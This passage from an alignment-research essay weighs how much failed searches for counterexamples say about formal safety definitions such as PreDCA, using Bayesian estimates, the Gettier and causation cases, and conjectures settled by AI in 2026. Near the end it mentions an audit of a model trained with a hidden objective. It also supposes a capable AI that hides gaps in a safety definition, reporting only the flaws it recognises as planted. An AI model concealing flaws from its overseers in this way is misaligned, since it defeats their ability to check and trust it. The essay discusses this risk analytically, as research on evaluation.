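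Kosoy and Appel had considered almost the same repair in 2021. They called it a "cheap way to escape monotonicity" and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. Nobody has yet shown whether it does. The revised theory still has no theorems about how well its agents learn, which its developers regard as its biggest remaining gap. Kosoy also thinks the old principle was partly right, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't become confident that it isn't running anywhere. This limits what any theorem about the agent's learning could guarantee.

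The repair doesn't fully answer Matolcsi's objection either. It stops the agent from assuming that programs run without leaving a physical trace, but a hypothesis could still leave open whether quarks physically contain computers that simulate suffering. The worst case would then include such computers, and the agent would again see little harm in adding another. Whether an AI values the absence of suffering therefore depends on its hypotheses as well as on the transform.

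### Do people have utility functions?

Kosoy has a further reply, specific to alignment, to the objection that people are too inconsistent to have utility functions. She argues that calling an AI "safe" or "aligned" means judging it by somebody's values, and choosing between designs means acting on those values, so both assume that people's values are at least approximately well-defined. She also suggests that if a person consists of several agents, these may cooperate so well that they behave like one.

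The argument works against the claim that people have no values at all, but it doesn't show that a person's approximate values are precise enough for a powerful optimizer. Two utility functions could describe someone's life equally well and, like $U_1$ and $U_2$, imply different actions once the AI has new options.

### Values fixed in the past

Soto worried that relying on the user's past would lock in the values of one person at one time, along with the quirks of their civilization. Kosoy doesn't consider lock-in a meaningful concern. If the user wants to be able to change their mind, or wants future people to make their own decisions, those wishes are part of the utility function the AI maximizes. The AI also infers the user's values from their whole policy, which includes how they would respond to arguments they haven't yet heard.

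That reply depends on the measure detecting such wishes. Suppose that adding "and let people revise these values later" to the user's inferred goal takes 10 bits. If the user has rarely had to act on this wish, the shortest policy that does as well as theirs might become only 3 bits longer. The more complete goal would then score 7 points lower than the simpler one. The penalty that excludes contrived goals could therefore also exclude a sincere value that has little effect on the user's policy, and the AI would then maximize the simpler goal.

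## How much it means that no counterexample has been found

A handful of people found most of the known faults in PreDCA, largely by reading and replying to Kosoy's posts. If they had looked just as hard and found nothing, PreDCA would have the kind of record Christiano hopes for in *My research methodology*, which is "some years of trying-and-failing" to break a training method.

What a failed search is worth depends on how likely it was to succeed if there was something to find. Let $p$ be the probability that a definition is flawed before anyone looks, and $m$ the chance that the search would miss an existing flaw. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

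$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose the prior probability $p$ that a definition has a flaw is 0.9, and each search finds an existing flaw half the time. One failed search lowers the probability of a flaw to 0.82. Five independent searches would all miss an existing flaw one time in 32, so five failures lower the probability to 0.22.

But searchers are rarely independent, because they have read the same papers and tend to imagine the same kinds of agent. Suppose all the searchers miss the same 30% of flaws, and each search finds half of the remaining flaws.

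| Failed searches | Independent searchers | Searchers with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Any number | Approaches 0 | Never below 0.73 |

Two independent searches give stronger evidence than any number of searches that share this blind spot. The inputs here are invented, and someone who started with a 0.5 probability of a flaw instead of 0.9 would end up at 0.23 instead of 0.73. Whatever the inputs, the limit depends on the share of flaws that none of the searchers could have found, and they are less able to estimate that share than any other input.

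### Failure-free trials and severe tests

The designer who tested 1,000 random policies was using the general rule that after $n$ trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. The rule assumes that the trials are random draws from the conditions of use. It therefore doesn't apply to a definition that has passed $n$ hard cases, because researchers choose those cases for being unusual.

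The 2023 definition of deception gave the right answer in seven cases. The exact version of the rule would put its failure rate below 35%, which means very little. The definition might be right about 99.9% of everyday conversations, yet it got the next two cases wrong, those about the spare tyre and the seat belts. The conditions of use also change once an optimizer searches among the systems that satisfy the definition, because the search favours systems that fall into its gaps.

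We also learn little from a failed search when the searcher is much weaker than the eventual optimizer. If a person finds only one in twenty of the gaps that the finished system could exploit, a failed search lowers the probability that a gap exists from 0.9 to 0.895. Twenty independent failed searches would lower it to 0.76. In practice, twenty searches would lower it less, because everyone would miss a gap that takes superhuman planning to find.

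The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if it would very probably have shown a claim to be false, had the claim been false. In the formula, this means $m$ has to be small. Mayo doesn't assign probabilities to hypotheses, so she wouldn't use the 0.9, which is an advantage here because nobody knows the right starting probability. A test can also be severe for one error and not for another. The five grids for attainable utility preservation were a severe test for trapped boxes but didn't test for helpers at all.

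Well-known cases are rarely a severe test of a definition, because a designer who has read the literature adjusts the definition until it handles them. The definition would then pass whether or not it was right.

### Definitions of knowledge

Philosophers have attacked definitions of knowledge for decades. On the traditional account, someone knows a statement if it is true, they believe it, and they have good reason to believe it. In 1963, Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with two counterexamples to this account. In one, a company president tells Smith that Jones will get a job, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and he has good reason for it, but it isn't knowledge.

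Before 1963, few people had tried to find counterexamples to this definition. Bertrand Russell had published one in 1948, about someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock, but he used it only to show that a true belief may not be knowledge. Philosophers didn't point out until after Gettier's paper that the person also had good reason for the belief.

Many people then joined the search and found problems with the repairs. One repair required that the person's reasoning contain no false step, so Smith's belief no longer counts as knowledge. Alvin Goldman described a driver who sees a real barn in an area full of convincing fakes. The driver relies on no false step, but many philosophers deny that he knows it's a barn. Robert Nozick proposed, roughly, that a person knows something only if they wouldn't have believed it if it were false. Saul Kripke then supposed that the real barn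 is red and nobody in the area can build a red fake. The driver now passes Nozick's test for "that is a red barn" but fails it for "that is a barn".

In 1994, Linda Zagzebski gave a recipe for producing such cases. It starts with a belief that is well supported but false through bad luck, then adds good luck that makes the belief true. The recipe works against any definition of knowledge in which good support doesn't guarantee truth, and a definition that requires a guarantee implies that people know almost nothing. Her argument is more useful than one more counterexample because it also covers definitions that nobody has written yet.

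This record suggests that 0.9 isn't too pessimistic for a definition of an everyday concept. The sample is biased, though, because people stop arguing about a definition once everyone accepts it. Alan Turing's 1936 definition of what a machine can compute is trusted partly because it has lasted ninety years, but also because other mathematicians started from different ideas and arrived at definitions that provably cover the same functions.

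### The Halpern–Pearl definition of causation

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of causation is more like a safety definition because it is formal, so anyone can calculate what it implies. On the simplest definition, one event causes another if the second wouldn't have happened without the first. This fails when Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. In 2001, Halpern and Pearl instead asked whether the effect depends on the cause when we hold certain other facts fixed, such as that Billy's rock hit nothing.

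Their first version also let us imagine changes to those other facts, and it allowed too many. In 2003, Mark Hopkins and Pearl published a case about a prisoner who dies if $A$ loads $B$'s gun and $B$ shoots, or if $C$ shoots:

$$\text{death} = (A \wedge B) \vee C.$$

$A$ loads $B$'s gun, $B$ doesn't shoot, and $C$ does. If $B$ had shot and $C$ hadn't, the prisoner's death would have depended on whether $A$ loaded the gun. The definition therefore counts the loading as a cause, although $B$'s gun never fired. The 2005 version also requires the effect to happen if we make only some of the imagined changes. If we take away $C$'s shot and change nothing else, the prisoner lives, so the loading no longer counts as a cause.

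In another case, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, although nobody has poisoned it. Under the 2005 version, the antidote counts as a cause of the person's survival, because survival would depend on it if the coffee were poisoned. Halpern's 2015 version holds other facts only at their actual values. Since there is no poison, the person would have survived without the antidote, so the antidote alone isn't a cause. But this version also allows combinations of facts to be causes, and "antidote and no poison" is one of them, so the antidote is still part of a cause. To address this, Halpern also ranks situations by how normal they are.

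The counterexample to the first version is tiny. Three yes-or-no facts can determine an outcome by 256 possible rules, and the facts have eight possible settings, so a computer could have listed all 2,048 cases. Somebody would still have had to read the verdicts and notice which ones were wrong. Two experts had missed this counterexample, although Pearl then helped to find it within two years.

### Conjectures that AI settled in 2026

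AI systems settled many long-standing mathematical conjectures in 2026, so we can check how strongly people's failure to refute them had suggested that they were true.

One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that there is some $c>0$ for which every algorithm needs time $2^{cn}$, where $n$ is the number of variables. Lance Fortnow describes the refutation in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch. OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly

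$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

which eventually falls below $2^{cn}$ for every positive $c$.

Gasarch had four favourite assumptions about which problems are hard. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), he reports that three turned out to be false within a month and that the fourth, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true. The conjecture is that even when 99% of certain equations can hold at once, it is extremely hard to find a solution that satisfies 1% of them.

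| Conjecture | Roughly how long it stood | What experts thought | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding three numbers that sum to zero takes about $n^2$ steps | 50 years | Most believed it | False, $n^{1.9992}$ is enough |
| Finding all shortest paths in a network takes about $n^3$ steps | 50 years | Most believed it | False for whole-number distances, $n^{2.9995}$ is enough |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 27 years | Most believed it | False |
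| Unique Games Conjecture | 24 years | They disagreed | True |
| Unit distance conjecture, in geometry | 80 years | Many had tried to prove it | False |
| Riemann hypothesis, about prime numbers | 167 years | Most believed it | True |

*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) describes the unit distance result, which an OpenAI model produced in May. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Barak's *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* records the lack of consensus on Unique Games. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson recalls that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had always believed the conjecture, but many of her colleagues doubted it.

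Age and expert confidence were poor guides to which of the six conjectures were true, though six famous conjectures are not a representative sample. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in Unique Games or in a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, though he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. The stronger version was disproved ten years later.

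Gasarch wrote down his reasons about two years before the refutations. One was that lots of people had worked on these problems without success, though he noted that this was not mathematical evidence. Between 15 and 20 problems are equivalent to the one about three numbers, so a substantially faster algorithm for any of them would have given one for all. The people working on them all missed the algorithm. They probably knew much the same techniques, so their failures were not 15 or 20 independent pieces of evidence that no such algorithm existed.

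The Exponential Time Hypothesis was also fruitful in roughly Kosoy's sense. Researchers derived many other results from it, for example that the obvious method of finding $k$ points in a network that are all connected to each other is essentially the best possible. But the hypothesis was false, though Fortnow points out that its consequences may still be true. Kosoy's argument is about definitions and theories rather than single conjectures, but this example is still a reason not to rely too heavily on fruitfulness.

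Some of these failures were narrow. Gasarch suggests replacing the $n^2$ conjecture with a similar one about $n^{1.5}$. In Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), he gives an even narrower example. A 1976 method for planning round trips guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, and some people thought no fast method could do better. In 2020, three researchers lowered that factor by $10^{-36}$, which is too little to matter to anyone planning a trip. A gap that small in a safety definition might be harmless too, unless an optimizer could find it.

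Counterexamples make up a minority of AI systems' successes in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results that OpenAI released in October (21%). Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, wrote in August that LLMs also find difficult proofs.

The figure of a fifth doesn't measure how often long-held beliefs turn out to be false, because a general proof can also refute a conjecture, and some counterexamples answer questions on which nobody had a firm opinion. But refutations are common enough that we shouldn't treat decades without a counterexample as almost a proof.

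### How definitions differ from conjectures

A proof of a conjecture ends the search for a counterexample. If the Unique Games Conjecture were proved, for example, it would no longer matter how hard people had tried to refute it. But no proof can show that a definition of honesty matches what people mean by honesty, so it will always matter how hard people have tried to find counterexamples to the definition.

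A counterexample to a conjecture is also easier to recognize than one to a definition, and a computer can often check it. Recognizing a counterexample to a definition requires judgment, and people may disagree, as some do about the driver and the barn. But a conjecture's translation into formal language works like a definition. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

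Christiano hopes that avoiding egregious misalignment in the worst case will turn out to be like a problem in theoretical computer science. In his experience, people surprisingly often either solve such problems or come to understand why they can't. He acknowledges that the alignment problem is much less precisely stated, and considers this a big reason for doubt.

Complexity theorists can sometimes prove that a search was bound to fail. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) mentions a standard example about P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Many arguments in the field would still work if every program could consult the same extra source of answers, called an oracle. Some oracles make P equal to NP and others make them different, so no argument of this kind can settle the question.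 Anyone who tried only such arguments would have failed whether or not P equals NP, so their failure isn't evidence either way. Similarly, if we could prove that a class of toy environments can't contain some failure, then not finding that failure there would be no evidence that a safety definition rules it out.

### When survival should count

A definition's survival is much better evidence when the people looking for counterexamples have different backgrounds and want to find one. Turing's definition of computability has had critics from mathematics, physics and philosophy, and a convincing counterexample would make its finder famous. By contrast, the people best placed to attack a new safety definition are often its author's colleagues. The Alignment Research Center paid for proposals that its own counterexamples didn't rule out. A similar contest could offer prizes for counterexamples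 to a published definition.

We also need a record of failed attempts to judge how much a failed search means. Aaronson reports that OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 problems, so we know that it failed on roughly nine in ten. If it found existing flaws in definitions as often as it solved those problems, 9% of the time, one failed search would lower a 0.9 probability of a flaw only to 0.89. Researchers seldom publish unsuccessful searches for counterexamples, so for most definitions we can't do even this rough calculation.

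Many failed searches for a counterexample can still mislead if nobody checks how good the searches were. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* warns of a similar problem with counting independent arguments for a plan's safety. A paper might claim to have so many arguments that the plan would stay safe even if six assumptions failed, when none of the arguments is conclusive.

The most direct way to measure how well a search finds flaws is to plant some. Researchers could introduce faults into several definitions, as mutation testing does with software, and mix these with the definition they want to test, without telling the searchers which is which. If the searchers found 10 of 20 planted flaws, we would estimate $m$ at 0.5.

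The rule for failure-free trials applies here if the planted flaws resemble real ones. Even if the searchers found all 20, we could be 95% confident only that they find more than 86% of such flaws. If they missed the other 14%, a definition that had a 0.9 probability of being flawed before the search would still have a 0.56 probability after they found nothing wrong. If they had found all of 300 planted flaws, the same calculation would give 0.08.

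A team at Anthropic did something similar with a model instead of a definition. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), they trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four other teams to work out what was wrong with it, and three of the four succeeded.

Planted flaws may be too easy to find, because somebody had to think of them. Flaws that experts once missed make a better test. A researcher could give a searcher the 2001 definition of causation and see whether the searcher finds the case of the unfired gun. An AI model has probably read about that case, so testing an AI requires unpublished counterexamples.

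### Whether AI searchers change the figures

AI searchers could make the shared blind spot smaller. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture uses a construction that Moshkovitz called "some alien craziness", unlike the ones people had been studying. If people alone can't find 30% of flaws, but people and AI together can't find only 10%, the lower limit on the probability of a flaw drops from 0.73 to 0.47. To get it below 0.1, people and AI together would have to be able to find all but about 1.2% of flaws.

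Software offers some evidence that AI finds flaws people had missed. According to *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), two widely used programs, cURL and OpenSSL, had more disclosed security flaws in 2026, and AI was credited with finding most of the additional ones. For Firefox and Microsoft, AI was credited with only a small share of the increase. The increase was also generally smaller for more severe flaws.

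AI searches are cheap to repeat. Leech and colleagues put the cost of each OpenAI result very roughly at \$100 to \$1,000. If each search had a 9% chance of finding a flaw when there is one, fifty independent failures would lower the probability of a flaw from 0.9 to about 0.07. But fifty attempts by one model aren't independent, because a flaw it misses once is probably one it tends to miss. Using another company's model may not help much. Anthropic published its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis soon after OpenAI did, which suggests that their models find many of the same things, and they may also miss many of the same ones.

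Faster searches make the number of years a definition has survived even less informative. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch says he would have thought a new method of multiplying matrices might be the best possible if AI had not improved on it in 35 days. OpenAI proved the method optimal before he had time to reconsider.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable AI search for counterexamples to formal definitions of honesty, deception or safe shutdown. The nearest work from 2026 is on software. Ma and colleagues used AI auditors to attack program specifications, and Sosso and colleagues used AI agents to audit a benchmark. Counterexamples to safety definitions are harder to find this way because someone has to judge each case. An AI could work out which agents satisfy a definition of safe shutdown, but people would have to decide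 which of those agents are really safe. If another AI made that judgment, it might miss the same problems as the first.

If this year's models search for a counterexample and find none, that is weak evidence that the definition will hold for a much more capable system. Developers could ask the more capable system to look for gaps, but a system that would benefit from a gap would have a reason not to report it. Planting flaws in the definition would expose a system that never reports flaws, but not one that can recognize the planted flaws and report only those.
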